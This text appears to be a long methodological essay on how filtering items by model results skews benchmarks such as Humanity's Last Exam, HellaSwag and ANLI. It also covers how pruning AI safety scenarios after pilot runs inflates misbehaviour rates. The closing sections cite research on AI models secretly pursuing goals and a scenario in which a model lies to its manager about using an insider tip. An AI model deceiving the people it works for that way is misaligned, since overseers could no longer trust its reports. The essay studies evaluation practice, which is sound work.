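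With a better model, the filter discards more sound items but no more faulty ones. If the model solves 95% of the sound items, 47.5 of those remain as well, and half of the retained set is wrong. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys in the pool, f is the model's failure rate on those items, and s is its success rate on sound ones, then:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

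| Sound items the reference model solves | Wrong keys in the retained set |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 83% |

Every row of the table uses e = 5% and f = 95%. In the 95% row, a later model that answered every item correctly would score about 50%, because the answer key would be wrong on about half the items.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, provide a real check on this arithmetic. They gave subsets of fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every item that at least one model got wrong. They judged 5% of the items to be faulty in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which leading models score about 95%. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. A team that built a "hard" version of one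 of these benchmarks from a leading model's failures could easily end up with mostly faulty items.

The same calculation works with HLE's counts. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, and the models failed 95% of those, they would account for about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions sent to human review, or 26%. This is a rough illustration, because nobody knows the error rate among the attempts. Retries could add more flawed questions, since an author who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may end up with an ambiguous one.

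### What the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is "noble". A model that gave a more conventional answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the exam's filter.

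The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse used its own tools, so it wasn't a disinterested auditor. But the exam's organisers also found a substantial problem. In a later version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, they report that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset. They add that the 18% would become 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

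Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba and its Qwen team, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all of the repaired questions had wrong answer keys.

Their test results allow a better estimate. On text-only questions whose problem or answer they had changed, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Over all the text-only questions, most scores rose by 7 to 10 points, and one rose by 11.5. If the changed questions account for the whole rise, they must make up about a quarter of the text-only set, and nearly every model's scores give almost the same fraction. This estimate doesn't count any faults among the uncertain questions.

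In the same results, models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the questions that were later changed, so they failed 80% to 92% of them. That failure rate is a little lower than the 95% in the calculation above, perhaps because some repairs fixed only the wording of a question whose key was already correct.

Alibaba's own models were among those tested, which is a reason for caution. But Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than most of its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it. The faulty items had lowered every model's score without changing the ranking, but they did affect the gaps between models. After the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

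The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale and the trading firm Jump Trading, found an even higher rate of faults. It began with 202 text-only physics questions. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each and failed 98 of them every time. Physics PhD students reviewed those 98 and decided that 86 had a faulty question or answer, that the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer to another four, and that GPT-5.6-Sol had really failed only eight. So 88% of the questions the model kept failing were faulty, as were at least 43% of all 202.

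Two students reviewed 84 of the questions and disagreed about 24, including 13 where one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. The students could see the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review, which may have made them more likely to side with the model.

The team then dropped the 86 faulty questions and ran the models on the other 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This is another outcome-dependent filter, because the students looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Converting the percentages into numbers of questions shows what happened:

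| | Before: average correct out of 202 | After: average correct out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5 (47.3%) | 91.2 (78.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 (47.0%) | 87.8 (75.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 (41.0%) | 75.2 (64.9%) |

Every model had slightly fewer correct answers than before, and the scores rose because the total number of questions fell. Excluding the 86 questions is reasonable if they were faulty, but the higher scores don't mean that the models answered another 30% of the questions correctly. Ansari and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6-Sol had often solved the excluded questions correctly but lost the point because the answer key was wrong.

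Two biases remain. Some of the 104 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at least once may be faulty, since a model can give the same wrong answer as the key or interpret an ambiguous question the way its author did. Vendrow and colleagues call their own count of faulty items a lower bound for this reason. The effect on the score is probably small. If ten of those questions were faulty and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90% on them, removing them would lower its 78.7% by about one point.

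The comparison between models is less reliable. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were nearly tied before the audit, and GPT-5.6-Sol led by 3 points afterwards. GPT-5.6-Sol had answered about four of the dropped questions correctly, and the other two models had each answered about seven correctly. Removing questions that one particular model failed tends to produce this pattern, although chance could also produce a difference of three questions, so the 3-point lead is poor evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at physics than Fable 5.

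### How much of this is the filter's fault

All three outside audits looked at published questions, so they can't show how common wrong answer keys were before the filtering. HLE also had other sources of error. Its questions are at the limit of what specialists know, and reviewers didn't have to check a question author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A $500,000 prize pool rewarded people for finding questions that models would fail. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam.

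SimpleQA, by contrast, shows that filtering on a model's failures doesn't have to leave a benchmark full of wrong keys. A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and the team kept only the questions where the two matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions as a final check. Wei and colleagues found a real problem with the question or its key in 2.8% of these, and so estimated an error rate of around 3%. But SimpleQA also had a much weaker filter and questions that people could look up, so its low error rate can't be attributed to the second answer alone.

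The calculation suggests that the filter and the brief review worsened each other's effects. If 5% of the answer keys in the pool are wrong, a strict filter and a good reference model can raise the error rate among the remaining questions from tolerable to serious, and reviewers who have only a few minutes for each question will miss many of the errors.

### Dropping the questions that a model never solves

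Some teams filter in the opposite direction. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied ways to choose the best of a model's 50 answers to the same question. They tested their method on 649 questions from HLE, after excluding those with no correct response. If all 50 answers are wrong, every method of choosing among them fails, so the question is no use for comparing methods.

A randomly chosen answer from Gemini 3 Pro was correct 52.1% of the time on this subset, whereas it scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions in tests by Zhai and colleagues. The filter alone would produce that increase if it removed 22% of the questions, since 40.4% divided by 0.78 is about 52%. Other differences between the question sets may have contributed. Some of the excluded questions probably had wrong answer keys, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong key even in 50 attempts, so this filter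 can also reduce the share of wrong keys in a benchmark.

The 52.1% shouldn't appear in a table beside ordinary HLE scores, but the comparison between methods is more reliable. Lee and colleagues report 54.3% for their method, 2.2 points better than choosing at random. Every method would score zero on the excluded questions, so restoring them would shrink all the gaps in the same proportion without changing the ranking. If the filter removed 22% of the questions, the gain on the unfiltered set would be about 1.7 points.

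### Testing the builders' case

The filter made HLE a test that the best models couldn't already pass, as intended. A year after its release, the models that Zhai and colleagues tested still scored from 20% to 40%, a range wide enough to tell many of them apart.

The filter was less successful at showing how much models still had to improve. Most of GPT-5.6-Sol's persistent failures came from faulty questions, so a score of 47% in physics wrongly suggests that a model fails half of the problems experts can set. This distortion grows as models improve, because they solve more of the sound questions and faulty ones make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

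The first scores also don't show that models in early 2025 could answer only 3% to 13% of expert questions. About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts failed to produce a question that none of the panel's models could answer. Even allowing for retries, experts seem to have had considerable trouble writing such questions, and the scores don't reflect that difficulty.

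## Adversarial filtering in SWAG, HellaSwag and AFLite

*SWAG* filtered on model results, as *Humanity's Last Exam* did, but it mostly kept each question and changed the wrong answers instead of dropping the whole question. A reader who checks only the number of discarded questions would miss this kind of filtering.

### How SWAG replaces wrong endings

A SWAG question gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The model has to choose the best of four endings. The right one is normally the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. The builders chose those three as follows:

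1. The language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption. Nine of them become the question's current wrong endings.
2. The builders split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. The classifier scores the endings in the other 20%. A wrong ending is easy if it scores lower than the real one. In each question, the builders swap two easy endings for unused ones with higher scores.
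5. They make a new random split, train a new classifier, and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
6. People check the result.

The next table shows four of the piano question's ten endings going through one round of filtering. The scores and the two discarded endings are invented, and the other endings come from the published question.

| Ending | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
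| "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" (real) | 0.50 | Stays as the right answer |
| "smiles with someone as the music plays" | 0.55 | Stays, because it beats the real ending |
| "opens the piano of the street" | 0.05 | Swapped for "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll" (0.60) |
| "is in the car, playing the road" | 0.20 | Swapped for "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" (0.30) |

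In the published algorithm, a new ending only has to score higher than the one it replaces. The dancers ending still scores below the real ending, so the builders may replace it in a later round. They can also remove an ending that fooled one classifier by luck, because the next round uses a new classifier. This makes the procedure less noisy than a filter that runs only once.

SWAG's classifier used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, its most common words and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. A crowd worker then picked the best two endings from a set containing the real one and five machine-written ones. The real ending was one of the two 73.7% of the time, and these cases became questions if enough usable wrong endings were left. The team removed any machine-written ending that the worker had called gibberish or ranked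 first. So people also influenced which questions got in. On the finished set, people scored 88% and the best models below 60%.

### Why HellaSwag needed a better writer

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag*, by largely the same team, investigates how. When the team showed BERT only the endings, without the context, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT could often recognise machine-written text without the information needed to follow the scene.

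A stronger classifier couldn't fix this alone, because adversarial filtering can only select from the endings that the language model generates. The team repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because even the best of those endings were too easy to recognise as machine-written. On endings from OpenAI's original GPT, it fell below 30%.

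HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its contexts came from ActivityNet video captions, which SWAG had also used, and from WikiHow articles. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%, while random guessing would score 25%.

### Selection from both sides

After the machine filtering, people got only 60% of the ActivityNet questions right because many of the wrong endings sounded realistic. HellaSwag then added several rounds of human filtering, in which workers saw the real ending and five machine-written ones. Each round kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. Some real endings were also unpopular with workers, so HellaSwag ranked the contexts by how likely workers were to pick the real ending. It kept the top 25,000 from ActivityNet and the top 45,000 of about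 80,000 from WikiHow.

| | People | BERT-Large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet, before human filtering | 60% | 25.5% | 34.5 points |
| ActivityNet, finished | 94.0% | 51.7% | 42.3 points |
| WikiHow, before human filtering | 93.5% | 41.1% | 52.4 points |
| WikiHow, finished | 96.5% | 45.0% | 51.5 points |

Human filtering doubled BERT-Large's score on ActivityNet, probably because BERT-Large had often chosen the same wrong endings that people found convincing. But human accuracy rose by about 8 points more than BERT-Large's, which widened the gap between them. On WikiHow, where people had found the questions easy before filtering, the gap hardly changed.

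Much of this filtering removed faulty questions. If a question has two equally good endings, choosing the "wrong" one doesn't show a lack of common sense. But keeping only the contexts with the most agreement also removes sound questions that people find hard.

Selecting questions that a model fails and people answer correctly can make people look more accurate than the model even when the two are equally accurate. As an extreme example, suppose a model and a group of people each get 70% of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. The model fails 300 questions, and the people get 210 of those right. A team that keeps only those 210 can report 100% for people and 0% for the model. HellaSwag's selection was much milder, but it also pushed the human score up and the model score down.

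The reported 48-point gap between people and BERT-Large on HellaSwag doesn't measure how far the model was behind at predicting what happens next. On SWAG, which tests much the same skill with easier wrong answers, the gap was about one point. The results do support the paper's narrower main claim, that there were tens of thousands of questions that people found easy and BERT-Large often got wrong, even after training on similar ones.

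The human score also has an advantage unrelated to the filter, because it uses the majority vote of five workers, while each model answered alone. If each worker were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least three of the five would be right 94% of the time. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because workers tend to get the same questions wrong.

### BERT-Large still came first

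BERT-Large had the highest score of any model even though it was used to filter the questions, a result that HellaSwag describes as surprising. GPT was next with 41.7%, and ESIM+ELMo, an older system that had scored 59% on SWAG, got 33.3%. These scores are good evidence that the questions were also hard for other models.

BERT-Large's first place on HellaSwag is weak evidence that the filter affected the models equally. BERT-Large had led ESIM+ELMo by about 27 points on SWAG, so it could lose many points to the filter and still come first. Its lead on HellaSwag was 14 points. The filter may have caused some of that drop, but leads also tend to shrink when all scores move towards chance.

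A more informative experiment by the same team used WikiHow questions that no person had checked. BERT-Large scored 63% on questions filtered with the smaller BERT-Base, but 41.1% on questions filtered with BERT-Large itself. A stronger filter makes questions harder for every model, so the 22-point drop can't all come from testing BERT-Large on questions it had filtered. A fairer test would compare BERT-Large's drop with GPT's drop between the same two versions.

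GPT narrowly beat BERT-Base, a model of about the same size, on HellaSwag, by 41.7% to 40.5%. Filtering with BERT-Large may have lowered BERT-Base's score, because the two models share weaknesses. GPT's score may also have been lowered, because GPT generated the wrong endings and might rate its own text as plausible. The small difference therefore shows little about which model had more common sense.

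### How AFLite drops whole items

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes entire items instead of replacing wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a set of puzzles about what a word refers to. In a typical puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

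WinoGrande started with 53,000 questions that had passed a human check. It used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and then discarded them. RoBERTa converted each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers called an embedding. In each round, AFLite trained 64 simple classifiers on these embeddings. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and predicted the answers to the rest, so a typical question received about 50 predictions in the first round. A question's score was the fraction of its predictions that were correct. AFLite removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions per round, counting only those that scored at least 0.75, and stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. That left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000.

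In one question that AFLite removed, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds them exciting, and the model must decide which toy "them" refers to. A model can answer correctly by matching the positive word "exciting" with the toy that the monkey loves. To prevent such shortcuts, the questions were written in pairs that differed only slightly and had opposite answers. But AFLite sometimes removed just one question from a pair, and about a third of the remaining questions have no partner.

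The effect of filtering is easier to study with AFLite than with HellaSwag. AFLite removes whole questions, and Sakaguchi and colleagues released about 31,000 of them, so anyone can test a model on both the removed and the retained questions. A HellaSwag question has no single unfiltered version, because its difficulty depends on which unused endings someone puts back.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to existing datasets, including SNLI, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They tried three filter models, including an older system called ESIM+GloVe.

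| Filter model | RoBERTa | BERT | RoBERTa's lead over BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.3% | 1.3 points | 88.1% |
| ESIM+GloVe | 78.9% | 74.7% | 4.2 points | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 61.8% | 9.6 points | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 57.0% | 5.6 points | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's lead was largest when BERT was the filter, and it shrank when RoBERTa was the filter, although those questions were harder. One would expect this if each model did worse than it otherwise would on the items it was used to select.

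Filtering also reversed the ranking of people and RoBERTa, which was 4.5 points ahead of people on the full set and 15.2 points behind them after filtering with its own embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues took the lower scores as a more accurate estimate of what models can do, since AFLite is meant to remove questions with shortcuts. But they acknowledged that it could also remove questions that are simply easy, and the 10-point fall in human accuracy suggests that it did. AFLite cannot distinguish easy questions that a model answers for good reasons from questions it answers using a shortcut.

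The models also trained on filtered data, which could have lowered their scores. The smaller amount of training data isn't the main reason for the lower scores, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. But filtering also changed the kinds of examples the models trained on, and the effect of that change can't be separated from the effect of filtering the test set.

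### Eighteen filter models compared

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering only the evaluation data. They trained AFLite's simple classifiers on training examples, then removed the evaluation examples that these classifiers predicted well. The models they evaluated had trained on the full training sets. They did this with 18 filter models on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI (a broader version of SNLI), and the multiple-choice commonsense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

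The tested copy of a model was also separate from the copy that supplied the embeddings. So every score came from a fresh run, and if a model did unusually badly on items filtered with its own embeddings, the most likely reason was a weakness that both copies had from their shared pretraining.

Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it, where chance is 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, especially on SNLI and MNLI. On the two commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

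Phang and colleagues attributed part of this to the scores being close together. Under a strong filter, nearly all the MNLI scores fell between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking. Any set of very hard questions would have the same problem, however it was chosen.

Noise doesn't easily explain the changes in ranking when each model was used as its own filter. Almost every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. The weakest models couldn't fall because they were already at the bottom. Noise would have tended to lower strong models and raise weak ones, but below-average models fell too. Sharing a pretrained model with the filter therefore seems to be a real disadvantage.

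Li found signs of both explanations in a newer benchmark, MMLU-Pro, whose builders dropped any MMLU question that enough models in a panel answered correctly. On the remaining MMLU questions, the order of models changed more than on comparison sets of similar difficulty. The changes were mostly among models scoring near chance and among descendants of Llama 2, a family that accounted for half of the panel's votes. Li didn't establish any reversal in rank between the filter models and unrelated systems. So panel filtering can affect a ranking, but that isn't a reason to distrust every comparison on MMLU-Pro equally.

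Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter model, the less people agreed on the labels of the remaining examples. Five people had labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MNLI, and the majority label became the official answer. When the vote is three to two, one person changing their mind could change the official answer. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which. HellaSwag's builders offset this tendency by keeping the contexts with the most agreement, but AFLite has no such step.

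Their experiments covered a limited range of models. Most of the 18 were encoders, which are built to represent text rather than generate it, and none was a large generative model like GPT-3. They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and not to use the filter model's own score as a measure of how hard a dataset is, but they didn't conclude that adversarial filtering is useless. A workshop version by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, in which a program alters existing examples to fool a model, and again found that rankings could be unstable.

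### Questions that people write to fool a model

People can also write questions themselves until a model gets one wrong. This procedure differs from AFLite, but it gives more evidence about what happens to the filter model.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset this way, using the same three-way task as SNLI. A writer saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that would make that answer correct. If the model chose the target answer, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model chose a different answer, other people checked that the target answer was correct. Only examples that fooled the model and passed this check went into the test sets.

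The filter was BERT-Large in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa models trained only on SNLI and MNLI.

| | MNLI | Round 1 (BERT filter) | Round 2 (RoBERTa filter) | Round 3 (RoBERTa filter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT's score of zero on round 1 comes from the run used to filter that round's items. RoBERTa does better than BERT on MNLI and far better on round 1, but worse on rounds 2 and 3, which were filtered with RoBERTa models. The RoBERTa in this table wasn't one of those filter models, which had trained on additional data. The filter models did even worse, scoring 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. A RoBERTa-Large that Phang and colleagues trained themselves also scored well below chance on both rounds.

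Random guessing would score about 33%, so lack of knowledge can't explain a score of 20%. The writers had found sentences that reliably led RoBERTa to a wrong answer. They faced a randomly chosen model from the group on each attempt, and Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of this class of model rather than of a single copy. This is useful to know about RoBERTa, but it makes rounds 2 and 3 a poor basis for ranking RoBERTa against BERT.

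The filter also affected the kinds of reasoning the examples required. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, classified the reasoning in 3,200 examples and found that 40.8% of those in round 1 depended on numbers. They suggested that BERT was bad at numbers and that writers had exploited this. Later filter models were trained on examples from earlier rounds, and the share fell to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Round 3 also added news, fiction and other texts to the Wikipedia passages, which may explain some of the fall.

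*Beat the AI* shows that part of a filter model's failure can be specific to one trained copy. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built the AdversarialQA dataset by having people write reading-comprehension questions against each of three models. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original copies answered none of the validation questions exactly right, while the retrained copies answered 10.7% (BiDAF, an older system), 19.7% (BERT) and 15.7% (RoBERTa) exactly right.

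Another part of the effect persisted after training on ordinary questions and all three adversarial sets. RoBERTa then scored higher than BERT on the questions written against BERT (55.1% to 52.1%), but lower on those written against RoBERTa (41.6% to 43.0%). The differences are small but fit the pattern in ANLI.

### What later models did to HellaSwag

In 2019, *HellaSwag* estimated that, unless methods improved, reaching human-level accuracy by scaling up training would take more than 100,000 years on a single graphics processor. Scores rose much sooner than this estimate suggested. Results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), an audit first released as *What the HellaSwag?*, imply a score of about 92% for Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Even the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 62%, well above BERT-Large's 47.3%.

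The audit suggests that many wrong endings no longer mislead models. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 validation questions and checked a sample of its judgements against people's. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of correct endings. In 85.1% of questions, at least one wrong ending was very implausible, such as one that recommends choosing car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

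They also removed the context, as the HellaSwag team had done with SWAG. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, and all ten models tested still answered the same 18% of the questions correctly. The 68% includes answers that were wrong both times, and it depends on the test method. Most of the tests scored each ending by how probable the model found its text, which favours well-written endings whatever the context. When OLMo 2, another 32-billion-parameter model, was shown all four options and asked to choose one, only half of its answers stayed the same. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 50%, which is still well above the 25% expected by chance.

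HellaSwag was meant to fix this problem in SWAG. Its filter removed the clues that BERT-Large could detect in GPT's writing, but later models detected others. Developers still report HellaSwag scores, including for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Chizhov and colleagues think such scores may still be of some use in engineering alongside other tests, but they don't recommend using HellaSwag alone to choose a model or measure common sense.

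Two studies from 2026 tested related filters on recent models, removing items that could be answered without the full question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) filtered QuALITY, a test about long passages. Three Google models answered 3,972 questions without seeing the passages, and the team dropped any question that at least two of them got right. This removed 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. On the remaining questions, Qwen3-8B, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 33% without the passages, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The team left the three filter models out of its QuALITY results table because the filter necessarily lowered their no-passage scores.

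*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested legal multiple-choice questions that a team had filtered until one model could no longer find the answers from the options alone. Most other models couldn't either, but GPT-5.6 still found 51.5% of them. The study also found that the filter lowered other models' scores more when their guesses from the options alone resembled the filter model's. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a model lost more points the more its errors overlapped with the filter's. But the relationship is based on twelve models and depends heavily on one of them, so the study presents it only as a hypothesis to test.

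## Scenarios dropped or kept after pilot runs

To test whether a model would misbehave at work, safety teams write simulated workplace scenarios, and the first draft often fails. An instruction may be ambiguous, a simulated tool may return nonsense, or the model may just do its job every time. So teams usually pilot each draft by running it a few times and reading the results, then keep, reword or drop it. Several people often make these judgements over some weeks, which makes the filtering much harder to reconstruct than AFLite's, an algorithm that its builders could publish in full.

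### Why teams drop scenarios

| Reason | Example | Does it depend on what the model did? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task | The instructions have two reasonable readings | Not necessarily |
| Unrealistic set-up | No company would give an assistant this much access | Not necessarily |
| No variation | Every model gets the same score | Yes |
| Too little of the behaviour | No misbehaviour in ten runs | Yes |

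Reviewers can find broken tasks and unrealistic set-ups without running a model, but they often look for them after a run. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, ran each scenario on three commercial agents and kept it only if two reviewers approved. The reviewers rejected scenarios for faults such as ambiguous prompts, unrealistic tools and wrong records of the correct steps. These faults don't depend on how the agents behaved, but reviewers who can see the agents' outputs may look harder for a fault when an agent has done something alarming than when the run went well. The physics audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* had this problem because its reviewers checked only questions that one model had failed.

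It can also be hard to tell a broken scenario from a bad model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) ran 12 scenarios ten times on each of three models. It counted the runs that met all the criteria and the runs that met none, partly to reveal problems in the agents or scenario design. An agent that fails every criterion might have been given an impossible task, or it might be incompetent or unsafe. If a team assumes the task was impossible and drops the scenario, it may be deleting the agent's worst results.

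Quality reviews usually cover only the scenarios that were kept. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators rated 160 of 960 automatically generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their ratings were passes. The most common faults were unclear roles and scenarios that didn't match their risk label. The sample came from scenarios that had already passed a filter, so the high pass rate is good evidence that the kept scenarios are sound but doesn't show whether the discarded ones were flawed.

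A pool of scenarios can be skewed towards those that elicit misbehaviour before anyone prunes it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had 100 people rate scenarios for plausibility, clarity and naturalness, which don't depend on how models score. But some of its scenarios came from exploratory probing with Petri, an auditing tool that generates conversations to look for concerning behaviour. Scenarios found this way are probably ones where some model has already behaved badly.

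Dropping material because it shows no variation is always outcome-dependent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of whether a type of training protects models from becoming misaligned, also used Petri. It kept 101 of Petri's 173 starting prompts because they were relevant to misalignment, which is a judgement about content. It also kept only 8 of Petri's 38 scoring dimensions, choosing those that concern misalignment and "discriminate between models". Those 8 made up most of the overall misalignment score. Dropping dimensions on which all the models score alike widens the average gap between models, much like deleting questions that every model answers correctly. If the team chose the dimensions using the same scores it later compared, some of the gap would also be noise.

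### One hundred scenarios, ten runs each

Suppose a team writes 100 scenarios. The model misbehaves in 2% of runs on 80 of them and in 30% of runs on the other 20, but the team doesn't know which are which. The team pilots each scenario ten times and keeps those in which the model misbehaves at least three times.

A scenario with a 30% rate has a 62% chance of producing three or more cases in ten runs, so about 12 of the 20 are kept. The chance for a scenario with a 2% rate is less than one in 1,000, so usually none of the 80 are kept.

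| | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| The 12 retained scenarios, in the pilot | 39% |
| The same 12, on fresh runs | 30% |
| All 100 scenarios | 7.6% |

The pilot figure is too high even for the retained scenarios, because the team dropped scenarios with a true rate of 30% if they happened to show fewer than three cases in the pilot. This is an example of regression to the mean.

Now suppose the team tests a mitigation, such as an extra line in the model's instructions, and the mitigation does nothing. The team already has ten runs per scenario without the mitigation, so to save money it only does new runs with the mitigation. The rate seems to fall from 39% to 30%, and the team reports that the mitigation removed almost a quarter of the misbehaviour.

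A mitigation that works will look more effective than it is. If it halves the misbehaviour rate in every scenario, the true rate on the retained set falls from 30% to 15%, but the team will report a fall from 39% to 15%, a reduction of 62% instead of 50%. Running the untreated model again on the retained scenarios would correct the 39% baseline, but those scenarios would still not represent the other 88. Across all 100, the mitigation lowers the rate by only 3.8 percentage points, from 7.6% to 3.8%.

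The 88 discarded scenarios still account for about half of the misbehaviour in the original 100. They include all the scenarios with a 2% rate and about eight of the 20 bad ones, which by chance showed little or no misbehaviour in the pilot. A team that studies only the scenarios it kept could miss a mitigation that works well on rare, less obvious failures.

The noise matters more when the scenarios differ less. Suppose the model misbehaves in exactly 10% of runs in every one of the 100 scenarios. About seven scenarios will show three or more cases in the pilot, and their pilot rate will average 32%. On fresh runs their rate will average 10%, so a useless mitigation tested on those runs will seem to remove more than two thirds of the misbehaviour. With 70 runs on each side of the comparison, the drop would usually be statistically significant in an ordinary test, because the test doesn't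 allow for how the team chose the scenarios.

Rewording scenarios has the same effect as dropping them. If a team keeps rewriting one scenario until it gets at least three cases in ten runs, and the true rate stays at 10% in every version, it will succeed after about 14 versions on average. The team will probably believe that the last rewrite raised the rate.

Choosing scenarios from one model's pilot runs can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model has the same two rates, 2% and 30%, and the same number of bad scenarios, 20, but only five scenarios are bad for both models. Each model misbehaves in 7.6% of runs over the whole pool. On the scenarios retained because of the first model's behaviour, fresh runs will show about 30% for the first model and 9% for the second. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the second model is more than three times as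 safe.

### Showing that a behaviour can occur

None of this matters much if the team claims only that the model can misbehave. In both examples the model did misbehave in the retained scenarios, and it will do so again if someone runs them enough times, regardless of which scenarios were dropped. Pruning is therefore a sensible way to look for failures, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a safeguard can be broken.

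An existence claim does depend on the cases being real. Suppose the model never misbehaves, but the AI judge that reads the transcripts wrongly flags 10% of them. As before, about seven scenarios survive, with a flagged rate of 32%, but every flag is a mistake. The filter has collected the judge's errors, just as filtering benchmark items can collect wrong answer keys. People therefore have to read the flagged transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues did something like this, comparing their judges' verdicts with their own readings and rewriting the judges' instructions until errors were rare.

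Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals often goes from showing that a behaviour exists to making stronger claims about it. They compare it with research in the 1960s and 1970s on teaching sign language to apes. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The field lost its funding after one of its members, Herb Terrace, recorded and systematically analysed everything his chimpanzee signed.

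Summerfield and colleagues discuss a scenario in which a model manages a stock portfolio, receives an insider tip, and sometimes lies to its manager about having used it. The researchers who ran the study called the result an existence proof and said they were not estimating how likely the behaviour was. Summerfield and colleagues praise such caveats but point out that they don't stop other people from citing the result as firmer evidence.

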